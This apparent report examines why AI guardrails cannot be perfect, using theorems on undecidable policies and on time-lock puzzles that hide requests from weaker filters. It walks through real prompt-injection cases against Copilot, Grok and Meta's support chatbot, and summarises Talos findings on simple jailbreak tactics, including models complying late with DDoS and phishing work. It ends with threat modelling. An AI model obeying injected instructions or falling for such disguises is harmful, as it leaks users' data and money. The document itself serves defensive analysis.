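*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and calls a guard exact if it blocks all of those and passes everything else. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can always work out in finite time whether a text is forbidden. This is because an exact guard and an algorithm that decides the policy are the same thing. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many allowed texts.

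An algorithm can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever take a certain harmful action. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if no such number exists, an unproved claim known as Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who watches the program may catch it opening the safe, but a million uneventful steps don't prove that it never will.

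A limit on how long programs may run makes the question decidable. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the limit allows. Limiting the length of text has a similar effect. Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard exists for each maximum length, though for an undecidable policy no single method constructs all of these guards.

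They also prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, which a guard can't, if the monitor is ordinary software that sees every action before it happens and can stop it. Nobody has to predict whether the program will try to open the safe, because the monitor can block the attempt. The company's mail rule works this way, and so do the checks that CaMeL makes before each tool call. The guarantee doesn't hold when the harm depends on what a message means. To stop false invoices, a monitor has to assess their content, which brings back the original problem.

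### Filters weaker than the model

Red Hat objected that a small filter can miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle that a larger model can solve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem.

They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver must find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help.

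In the theorem, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the request, but the filter doesn't. To the filter, the prompt is practically indistinguishable from a harmless one, so it can't reliably block such prompts without blocking harmless ones too. The result depends on several assumptions:

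- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** Decades of experience suggest that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, but nobody has proved it.
- **The filter is much faster than the model.** The formal theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the puzzle took a million steps, this would roughly mean filters limited to far fewer than 1,000 steps. It wouldn't cover a filter with half the model's computing power.
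- **The filter works from outside.** Its makers can question the model while training the filter, but the filter can't fully inspect the model's internal workings in use.
- **Harmless prompts vary a lot.** Otherwise there would be nowhere to hide the puzzle.
- **The model looks for the puzzle and solves it.** The theorem shows that such models exist, not that every model behaves this way.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system, which is more than the theorem proves.

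Weaknesses that seem contrived can still be exploited in practice. Ball and colleagues recall that in 2016 thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment in which disguised requests got past the filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the models could decode them and the filters couldn't. The attack needed no actual cryptography, so a gap in ability between filter and model is a practical problem even if no commercial model resembles the one in the theorem.

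A separate theorem concerns filters that read the model's answers. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't apply to a filter that looks for card numbers in plain text.

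Their main conclusion is that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Anthropic's first-stage probe is only partly outside the model, because it reads values that the guarded model has already computed. If the model has to decode a request before answering it, the decoded request may leave traces in those values that the probe can detect, but experiments are needed to find out whether the probe would recognise them.

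### From "no perfect filter" to "no useful filter"

A guard can make few mistakes in ordinary use even if its policy is undecidable. Amer and colleagues point out that for any model, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of its output. A guard could pass the harmless texts in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through and would wrongly block fewer than one output in 1,000. The argument proves that such a guard exists for every policy, but it doesn't provide a way to build one.

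A guard with a low average error can still leave a large risk, because attackers don't choose their texts at random. If attackers are behind a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5 per cent of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, that comes to $5 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else. No theorem gives σ for a particular product, so the company needs adaptive tests to estimate it.

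Pérez-Acle found the same contrast between ordinary and hostile cases when he simulated 2.2 million random programs. Programs that a gatekeeper couldn't settle were rare among them, but were certain to appear when somebody wrote programs specifically to defeat the gatekeeper. He acknowledges that random programs may not resemble the ones that AI agents write.

He also describes an easier task for the gatekeeper. It can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. For example, an assistant that only books meetings could accept a few fixed forms of request and reject the rest. It would reject many harmless requests, but nobody needs it to handle those.

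Some impossibility theorems cover much less than their titles suggest. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only guardrails that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no such guardrail can at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every output safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and anything below 0.5 is safe. The guardrail must leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave a prompt scoring exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

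This theorem does not apply to a filter that simply rejects prompts, because rejection is an abrupt change. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, model training and human review, which make up most of the guardrails companies use.

Other results are broader but still concern whether a defence can be perfect. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) concludes that if a model represents instructions and data in the same way, no defence inside it can have a failure rate of zero. This supports David C's view of prompt injection, but a failure rate above zero could be one in ten or one in a billion. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) uses undecidability to argue that content filters have a structural weakness, but accepts that several layers together can be "safe enough for many deployments".

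### Virus detection

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. For any proposed detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. If the detector labels it a virus, the program does nothing, so the detector is wrong in both cases. Amer and colleagues cite Cohen's result as a precedent for theirs.

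Companies kept buying antivirus software anyway, with good reason. Many malicious programs are copies or variants of known ones, and vendors can update their products to detect new ones as they appear. Antivirus software usually misses a program because it is new or well disguised, not because of a logical paradox. Sensible companies also restrict what users can install and keep backups, so that a missed virus does less damage. Cohen's theorem gives buyers reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfect detection, but it doesn't help them choose between two imperfect products.

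The comparison with antivirus software probably overstates the effectiveness of guardrails in one respect. A disguised virus still has to run as a program, which limits how its author can change it. An attacker can freely reword a request to a language model, and the model will often still understand it. A guardrail that recognises known attacks may therefore become less effective faster than antivirus software does, though only measurements can show how much faster.

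### Which practical claims the theorems refute

| Claim | What the theorems imply |
|---|---|
| "It blocks all harmful text and nothing else, however long the text" | False if the definition of harm is undecidable, as Amer and colleagues prove |
| "A small filter outside the model can make any model safe" | False if time-lock puzzles exist, as Ball and colleagues prove |
| "We watched the program for a month, so it will never do harm" | Doesn't follow, because the next step may be the harmful one |
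| "It stops 95 per cent of attackers who adapt to it" | May be true, and only testing can show it |
| "The assistant can't send email outside the company" | May be true, and provable if software checks every message |
| "Guardrails are useless" | No support from any of these results |

A company can avoid some of the difficulty by changing its requirements. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, because a finite record can then prove that it complied. No finite record can prove that a program never sends anything harmful. The company could instead require the program to record a signed approval before its first message, and check the record without judging what the message means.

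## What real attacks show

The makers and critics of guardrails also disagree about whether real attackers are skilled enough for a filter's gaps to matter.

Documented attacks can help settle the dispute if we look at how each defence failed. A guardrail may check an attack and misclassify it, in which case a more accurate guardrail would help. It may never check the step that does the harm, and then greater accuracy won't help until someone moves the guardrail to cover that step. Or the system may have more privileges than its job requires, so an attacker who manipulates the model can do damage that tighter privileges would have prevented. Many attacks combine these failures.

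### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their work files and messages. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context, which is the text available to the model when it writes an answer. A hostile supplier could have used this attack against a company like the one with the email assistant.

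Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Copilot's defences on both input and output. Microsoft's injection classifier misjudged the email, and link redaction, which is meant to keep dangerous links out of Copilot's answers, missed a way of getting data out. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) recognised the lethal trifecta in the attack and wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

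The attack was a demonstration, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, a score that measures how bad an attack could be. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May.

The patch closed this route, but Copilot still had to read private files alongside strangers' text. In June 2026 another security firm, Varonis, demonstrated a similar theft from the business version of Copilot, this time requiring one click. The Next Web reports that the attack worked despite that version's additional guardrails.

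### Copilot again, in August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, although some press reports said it was in the business product. A user can connect Copilot Personal to Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and a calendar. It could then read whole emails, fetch web pages and write to a memory that carries over into later conversations.

Copilot's main protection was a rule that a prompt runs only after the user presses a key or clicks to send it. Varonis found an undocumented setting that skipped the rule, so opening a malicious link was enough to run an attacker's prompt in the user's logged-in session. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's answers about why such an attack would be impossible. In tests, they used the flaw to search a mailbox and send what they found to an outside server.

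This attack worked because the rule about user action, a deterministic control, had a hidden exception. It did not require a classifier error. Once the exception applied, the attacker's text counted as the user's own request, so a filter that screens only outside content would not have examined it.

Varonis also found that a hostile web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. Changing the password or logging out, the usual responses to a suspected attack, didn't remove them.

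According to Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked*, Microsoft partially fixed the flaw in February by stopping links from filling in the prompt box, and made more extensive fixes in August. In its advisory, Microsoft lists no known exploitation and says it has fully mitigated the flaw, but doesn't explain how, so outsiders can't tell whether it reduced Copilot's access or only removed the exception. Varonis advises users to disconnect any app they don't need, which would have limited the damage even before anyone knew about the flaw.

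### Grok and the unreadable instructions

Two days after Microsoft's August fix, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) described an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok could read the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts in the current conversation. It could also run code and open web addresses. When a user asked it to summarise a hostile page, Grok decrypted instructions hidden in the page and sent the user's information to the attacker without warning the user.

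A filter that checked the page would have found the instructions only in encrypted form. They became readable after that check, when Grok ran code to decrypt them, and Grok treated the output as more trustworthy than the page. The theorem by Ball and colleagues describes a similar gap between filter and model, but this attack needed no special puzzle. The key was on the page, so a filter could have recovered the instructions by running the decryption.

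Grok also had no effective control over outgoing data. Adversa recommends asking the user before an agent contacts a new destination and showing them exactly what it will send. Adversa sells a product that it says stops such attacks, but a company can follow this advice without buying it.

Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce the theft on 19 August. A related attack made Google's Gemini produce content it normally refuses. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that this attack had become less successful by August, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. They had not reported it to Google, whose vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks.

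Ordinary software could have stopped the data from leaving in both August cases, even if the model had obeyed every hostile instruction. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) therefore seems too pessimistic in concluding from these cases that models can't solve the underlying problem, so developers have no option but to build guardrails.

### Accounts and money that people actually lost

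The Instagram thefts are the clearest case of criminal use. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that thieves asked Meta's support chatbot, which helped people locked out of their accounts, to link new addresses to their victims' accounts. The chatbot then sent password-reset codes to those addresses. The thieves defaced the Obama White House account and said they had taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars.

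The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The number of stolen accounts may be lower, because Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general says only that attackers had "potentially" compromised accounts there.

No published account describes a guardrail that tried to stop these requests. According to CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked* (2026), Meta says the recovery tool worked as intended and the bug was in a separate part of the code. This explanation is convenient for the chatbot's makers, but if it is true, a better chat filter would not have fixed the bug. The thieves said the method failed on accounts with a second login step, so a check outside the conversation apparently stopped them there.

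Meta responded by removing the privilege. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* reports that the company disabled the chatbot, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords.

A smaller loss in May involved two AI systems. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the theft at $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency. An attacker posted a disguised message, and Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply. Another bot, Bankrbot, treated the reply as an order to transfer money. CryptoSlate could not examine the deleted original message for its report, *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, so the details are less certain than in the other cases. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80 per cent of the money was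 returned.

Translating a message is harmless in most settings. To flag this translation as harmful, a guardrail on Grok would have needed information that another company's bot was reading Grok's replies and could spend money based on them.

The five cases call for different remedies:

| Case | Would a more accurate filter have helped? | What could have stopped the harm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, if it had flagged the email | A complete block on sending data out through links |
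| Copilot, August 2026 | Probably not, because the prompt counted as the user's | No exceptions to the rule on user action, or fewer connected apps |
| Grok data theft | Not at the entrance, where the text was unreadable | Approval before contacting a new address |
| Instagram | Probably not, because the request looked ordinary | Proof that the new address belongs to the account's owner |
| Crypto wallet | Probably not, because translation is harmless | The owner's approval for large transfers |

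Professional researchers found the three data-theft flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used them. In the two real thefts, no attacker is known to have evaded a classifier trained to catch injections. These cases are therefore little evidence that criminals are already searching for small gaps in good filters, but they do support the view that companies give AI systems too much power.

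Hard limits can fail too. A hidden exception defeated the rule on user action in Copilot, and Meta attributes its failure to a bug in ordinary code. Companies need to test their hard limits against attacks as seriously as they test their filters.

### What attackers type

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, provides much better evidence about attackers' skill. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompts and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed online from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These attackers were trying to misuse a model, so the study concerns jailbreaks and provides little evidence about injections.

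Talos found only simple disguises. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying the target was their own server or part of a hacking competition, and the model complied. Other users split a project into harmless-looking parts or wrote a general permission into the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session.

Some models did refuse, but often late or inconsistently. One user was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written a working version. In another case, a model called a bulk email campaign "phishing-adjacent", then withdrew the objection when the sender claimed that the recipients were former users of his website, which his own files contradicted.

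A more accurate text filter would not solve this problem, because a security tester and a criminal can send the same request. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed. Talos found one apparently honest researcher whose instructions listed the systems a client had authorised him to test, but a criminal could write an identical list. Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do security work for a living.

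Providers could instead verify the claim, for instance by asking users to prove that they control a website before the model helps attack it. They could also look for patterns across sessions, although this means examining more of their honest customers' work. Even then, some attackers would switch to other models. When one user's model refused to look for weaknesses in an app, the user switched to a model without safeguards, which complied.

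Hacking requests are harder to filter than requests about chemical weapons, where few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions. The Talos study is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but strong evidence against relying on a provider's guardrails to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

The attackers' own skill still limited what they achieved. Novices built working tools but couldn't improve them. One operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A more capable operator, with only novice-to-intermediate programming skills, entered 9,180 computers as targets in an automated attack and collected data from 54 of them. Talos expects more capable attacks soon, so a company shouldn't assume that attackers will stay this limited.

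The sample is biased because it includes only people careless enough to expose their files. Talos also doesn't report how many requests the models refused. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave few traces, so the study may understate how often guardrails work. But careless attackers are probably less skilled than average, which makes their success more worrying.

The public web also contains few advanced attacks. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched a large archive of web pages for prompt injections. SecurityWeek reports that Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions telling AI agents to stay away, along with some malicious attacks. Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes the researchers, who say they saw no significant number of advanced attacks and infer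 that attackers had not yet used published research at scale.

This agrees with the finding by Chen and colleagues that injections from real websites rarely worked unless someone improved them. But Google searched an archive of public web pages for known patterns, so it would have missed new kinds of attack and hostile emails. It left social media for a later study.

### Missing incident data

Public cases can't show how often guardrails work. Researchers publish when they break a famous product, but a company has little reason to announce that its filter blocked 1,000 hostile emails. Companies that lose data may also keep quiet or never notice. The Instagram thefts began on 17 April, but Meta didn't discover them until 31 May, the day instructions began to spread on Telegram. Varonis warns that the Copilot theft would have looked like ordinary traffic, so "no known exploitation" is weaker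 evidence than it sounds that no data was stolen.

Databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor with summaries written by AI. Its entry *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes the Grok demonstration as directly linked to harm and mentions stolen passwords, which aren't in Adversa's list of the data taken. The monitor also has an entry for the August Copilot flaw, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Anyone who uses the number of entries as a count of real attacks will therefore include demonstrations as well as thefts.

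Providers could publish far more without exposing their customers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a year of malicious AI use in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a report for Anthropic, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. A similar report on guardrails would need to include the number of confirmed attacks, how many the filter caught, how many of the rest another control stopped, how many caused a loss, and whether the attacker changed tactics after being blocked.

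The number of attacks that nobody noticed is the hardest to obtain, but one way to estimate it is to compare two independent searches of the same messages. If a filter finds *a* real attacks, a separate review finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. Suppose the filter finds 200 and the review finds 50, including 40 that the filter also found. The estimated total is 200 × 50/40 = 250, so the filter missed about 50. The true total is probably higher, because attacks that are hard for a filter to recognise may also be hard for a reviewer.

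A company whose mail server already blocks outside addresses could run an experiment to measure the filter's value more directly. The filter would block suspicious emails for a randomly chosen half of the staff and only record them for the other half. The company would then count, for each group, the messages that the assistant tried to send because of hostile emails and the server rejected. If the counts were similar, the filter would be adding little against the attackers this company faces. If the filtered group had far fewer, the filter's makers would have the evidence from real use that they now lack.

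## Threat modelling the system, its inputs and its outputs

A company that wants to switch on its email assistant next month has to decide, without waiting for better incident data, where a detector is enough, where it needs a hard limit and which features to leave out. Security engineers make such decisions with a threat model, a written account of what they want to protect, from whom, the routes an attacker could take, and what they will do about each one.

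A team can usually work out what would happen if a detector missed one hostile email, which is easier than deciding whether guardrails work in general. If the result would be a slightly wrong summary, a detector may be all the company needs, but if it would be a stolen contract, the company also needs a protection that still works when the detector fails.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024):

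1. "What are we working on?" The team draws the system and the data that moves through it. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it invites people to reopen finished parts, which are expensive to change.
2. "What can go wrong?" Managers and engineers can both answer this without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" A team can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it, for example to an insurer. It can also drop a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents and never uses them again.
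4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks whether its work was effective and whether it took a reasonable amount of effort.

Some users of the framework, including AWS, use the last question to ask whether the job was "good enough". Shostack thinks this can help beginners but draws attention away from long-term results.

AI changes the answers to threat modelling's questions more than it changes the questions. Shostack (2026) finds in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models without extension. But any text that a model reads can act as an instruction, so "What can go wrong?" has many more answers. Shostack describes the best available defences against problems specific to language models as "probabilistic, rather than reliable", which limits the answers to "What are we going to do about it?"

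The diagram should mark every trust boundary, meaning a point where data or requests pass between parties that the company trusts to different degrees. People easily forget to mark them. A student on one of Shostack's courses called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries.

### Where to look for threats

A team can use existing lists of threats rather than think of every threat itself. Shostack's PHANTOM-B lists eight things to consider about a language model, including prompt injection, over-reliance on the model and a lack of ordinary security work. It leaves out defences, and it covers only threats to people who use a model, not to those who train one. Shostack rates it as easier to learn than most rival lists, though not easier than OWASP's. He is rating his own list, but eight items are bound to be easier to learn than MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026),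 which is a large catalogue of attackers' tactics against AI systems and suits people who plan attack tests.

OWASP keeps one list of risks for applications that use a language model as a component, and OWASP (2025) released another for agents, where the model acts. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the agent risks include malicious content that changes an agent's goals, misuse of legitimate tools, and agents that leak or extend access they have inherited. Both lists apply to the email assistant. OWASP's guide to agent threats also includes example threat models that a team could use as templates.

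OWASP (2026) updated its Top 10 list for language-model applications in August and checked it against real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the votes but would have fallen out of the top ten on the incidents alone.

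OWASP attributes the low count to companies defending against injection so hard that few clean attacks reach the databases. That may be part of the reason, but vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, and a company that loses a file to a hostile email has little reason to add an entry. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how well the defences work. The votes and the incidents agreed much better about excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third.

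NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), helps describe the attacker in a threat model. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. These distinctions matter because a defence may stop someone who can only send the company email but not a former employee who knows the system prompt, or the reverse. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. The public can comment until 18 December, so some of the terms may change.

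The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025 to succeed its specification TS 104 223. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and to do so again whenever they introduce or update a setting. It also warns that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after controls are in place, and it requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve. A vendor that follows the standard therefore can't sell a guardrail as a complete defence against prompt injection.

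### Brauchler's method

A team can learn from these lists what kinds of thing go wrong, but not where to look in its own system. Brauchler's method is better for that. His principle is that a company should trust a model exactly as much as the least trusted text the model is reading. The same limit applies to whatever the model writes, so a summary of a stranger's email deserves no more trust than the email itself. A second model that checks the summary is also reading text influenced by the stranger.

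To apply the method, Brauchler first traces how text that an attacker can write moves through the system. He then draws a table of sources (where an attacker gets in) against sinks (where harm is done). In his example, an attacker who can write an account description may be able to steal a conversation through the formatting of the chat window, or change the application's settings through a tool that writes its configuration. The team looks for people who can write to a source and would gain from reaching a sink.

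The last step is to replace every model in the design with an attacker and see what damage follows. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) calls this "Models-As-Threat-Actors". Detectors are models too, so in practice the team assumes that every guardrail fails every time.

Assuming that the model is hostile lets the team measure how bad a failure would be, and the team can estimate separately how often failures will happen. The assumption sounds extreme when the newest models resist nearly all the injections in some tests, but a team that confuses likelihood with severity can end up using a 99 per cent detection rate to justify a dangerous design. Brauchler also allows a more precise version, which treats a model as hostile only while it is reading untrusted data. This makes little difference for an assistant that reads strangers' email all day, but it does let the assistant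 keep more powerful tools for a request that involves only the company directory.

OWASP now recommends a similar starting point. In the announcement of its 2026 resources, Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language models, says security teams should assume that AI will sometimes fail and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

### The email assistant: the system

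Suppose employees have asked for a more capable assistant than the company first planned. Besides reading and sending email and searching shared documents, it can look up contracts in a database, write and run short programs to compare prices, remember preferences between sessions, and pass invoices to a separate agent that makes payments.

The assets are the contracts, the mail, the money and, less obviously, the company's ability to write in its employees' names. People trust a message from a colleague's account more than one from a stranger, and an attacker who controls the assistant can exploit that trust.

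The model's provider may update it while the company is using it. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. A model may also have abilities that the job doesn't need. If the assistant never has to interpret pictures, turning that ability off removes one place where attackers can hide instructions.

Prompts need protection from tampering, and ETSI recommends logging every change to them. Keeping them secret is much less useful. The 2026 OWASP list, as Invicti quotes it, advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover everything in the model's hidden context, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. That context should therefore contain no passwords. Memory is riskier than prompts because the model writes to it. A false preference that the assistant saves after reading one hostile email could affect every later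 session.

The choice of credentials has the largest effect on the rest of the threat model. The easiest design gives the assistant one account that can read every mailbox and contract, but then any employee who jailbreaks the assistant can read them as well. Brauchler recommends that the software behind the assistant attach the current user's permissions to every tool call, without showing the model how the authorisation works. A jailbreak then gives an employee access only to what she could already open herself.

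The suppliers include the model's provider, the hosting platform, the detector's vendor and the makers of any connectors to other software. A connector's description of its tools goes into the model's prompt, so the connector's maker can also add text to the prompt. ETSI requires a security assessment of each external component.

Logs belong in the diagram as well. They hold copies of confidential mail, so they need at least the same protection as the mailboxes. If the company's AI tool for reading security alerts also reads these logs, a hostile email can reach a second model through them.

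### The inputs

| Source | Who can write to it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's developers | Fully |
| Connectors' tool descriptions | Each connector's maker | As far as that maker |
| The employee's request | The employee, and anyone whose text she pastes in | Up to her own permissions, less if she pastes |
| Incoming email and attachments | Anyone | Not at all |
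| Shared documents | Staff, and suppliers who upload files | As far as the least trusted person who can edit them |
| Contract database | Legal staff, though suppliers fill in some text fields | Fully for dates and amounts that staff have checked, not at all for suppliers' text |
| Memory | The assistant, after reading any of the above | As far as the least trusted text it had read |

The middle column matters most. Companies tend to trust a document because it is on their own server, but it is more useful to know who put it there. Dehghantanha (2026) maps the trust boundaries in systems that combine models with tools and document search, and lists poisoning the document stores as one of the main types of attack.

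Red Hat suggests labelling each piece of retrieved text with its origin and a trust level, such as "untrusted external" or "internal but user-generated". A label that goes only into the prompt is a guardrail, because the model may ignore it. The label becomes part of a deterministic control when ordinary software reads it and disables a tool in response.

### The outputs

When a model reads an attacker's text, its output may contain whatever the attacker wanted, so any program that receives the output should treat it as if the attacker had typed it. Developers often don't, because the output comes from inside their own system and is usually well written.

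The dangers of a model's output depend on where it goes. Links and image addresses can leak private data, and the 2026 OWASP list now covers programs that fetch them without waiting for a click. Brauchler describes an attacker who induces a model to insert a comma into a spreadsheet export where commas separate the columns, so that the next program reads the wrong values.

If the model only supplies a name for a fixed, parameterised database query, its output can't become a database command, although a hostile email can still influence the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises against running database commands that a model has written, and against automatically executing any model output as code. It also recommends checking that output has the expected format and encoding it for its destination, so that a web page, for example,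 displays code as text instead of running it.

The assistant's output can also go to other agents. The payments agent may treat a message from the assistant as an instruction from a trusted source, even though a stranger's email may have shaped the whole message. Sotiropoulos, in slides that NIST hosts, lists insecure protocols between agents among the risks that agents add to those of earlier AI systems.

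Restricting what an output can express can make it safer. In Brauchler's example, a shopping assistant needs advice from customer reviews, which anyone can write. A model without access to the shopping tools reads the reviews and returns only the product number of a raincoat. A more privileged model, which never sees the reviews, offers that coat to the customer, who confirms the purchase. A product number can't carry instructions from a hostile review, but the review can still cause the assistant to recommend a bad raincoat. The restriction therefore limits the kind of harm a review can do without ensuring a good recommendation.

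Narrow outputs can also leak secrets slowly. If an attacker can repeatedly ask yes-or-no questions, *n* answers can distinguish up to 2*ⁿ* possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one number in a million. Brauchler calls this an oracle attack. Limiting requests slows the attack, but keeping the secret away from the model that answers is a better defence.

### Sources against sinks

The company can now combine the two lists in a table, with the pairs it considers dangerous in bold. The table covers only the four sources that are easiest to influence, so that it stays readable.

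| Where the output goes | Outside email | Shared documents | Memory | Employee's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply on the employee's screen | False claims | False claims | False claims | Low risk |
| Links and images in the reply | **Data theft** | **Data theft** | **Data theft** | Low risk |
| Email to colleagues | **Fraud in her name** | **Fraud in her name** | **Fraud in her name** | Low risk |
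| Email outside the company | **Data theft** | **Data theft** | **Data theft** | Nothing she can't do already |
| Contract database | **Altered contracts** | **Altered contracts** | **Altered contracts** | **Access to others' contracts** |
| Programs it writes and runs | **Control of the server** | **Control of the server** | **Control of the server** | **Control of the server** |
| Memory | **Lasting manipulation** | **Lasting manipulation** | **Lasting manipulation** | Low risk |
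| Payments agent | **False payment** | **False payment** | **False payment** | **Payment beyond her authority** |

The columns for email, documents and memory are identical because one model reads all three and can use any tool afterwards. A detector that screens only incoming email would therefore leave the documents and memory columns unchanged. The company achieves more by working row by row, because a limit on a sink applies to every source.

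| Where the output goes | Choice | What the company does | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply on the employee's screen | Add a guardrail, accept the rest | A detector screens what the assistant reads, and the reply names the email behind each claim | She believes a false claim |
| Links and images in the reply | Remove the capability | The window shows plain text and loads nothing | She copies a bad address by hand |
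| Email to colleagues | Enforce a rule, monitor | The assistant writes only to people she has named, from its own address, with a warning label | A colleague believes a false claim |
| Email outside the company | Ask a person | She approves the recipient, text and attachments | She approves without reading |
| Contract database | Enforce a rule | Fixed, read-only queries run with her permissions | An attacker influences which of her contracts it reads |
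| Programs it writes and runs | Remove the capability | A fixed price calculator replaces them | Unusual comparisons need manual work |
| Memory | Remove the capability | She sets preferences in a form that the model can't change | She repeats herself more often |
| Payments agent | Enforce a rule | It accepts only the number of an invoice that finance has approved and not yet paid | It pays an approved invoice too early |

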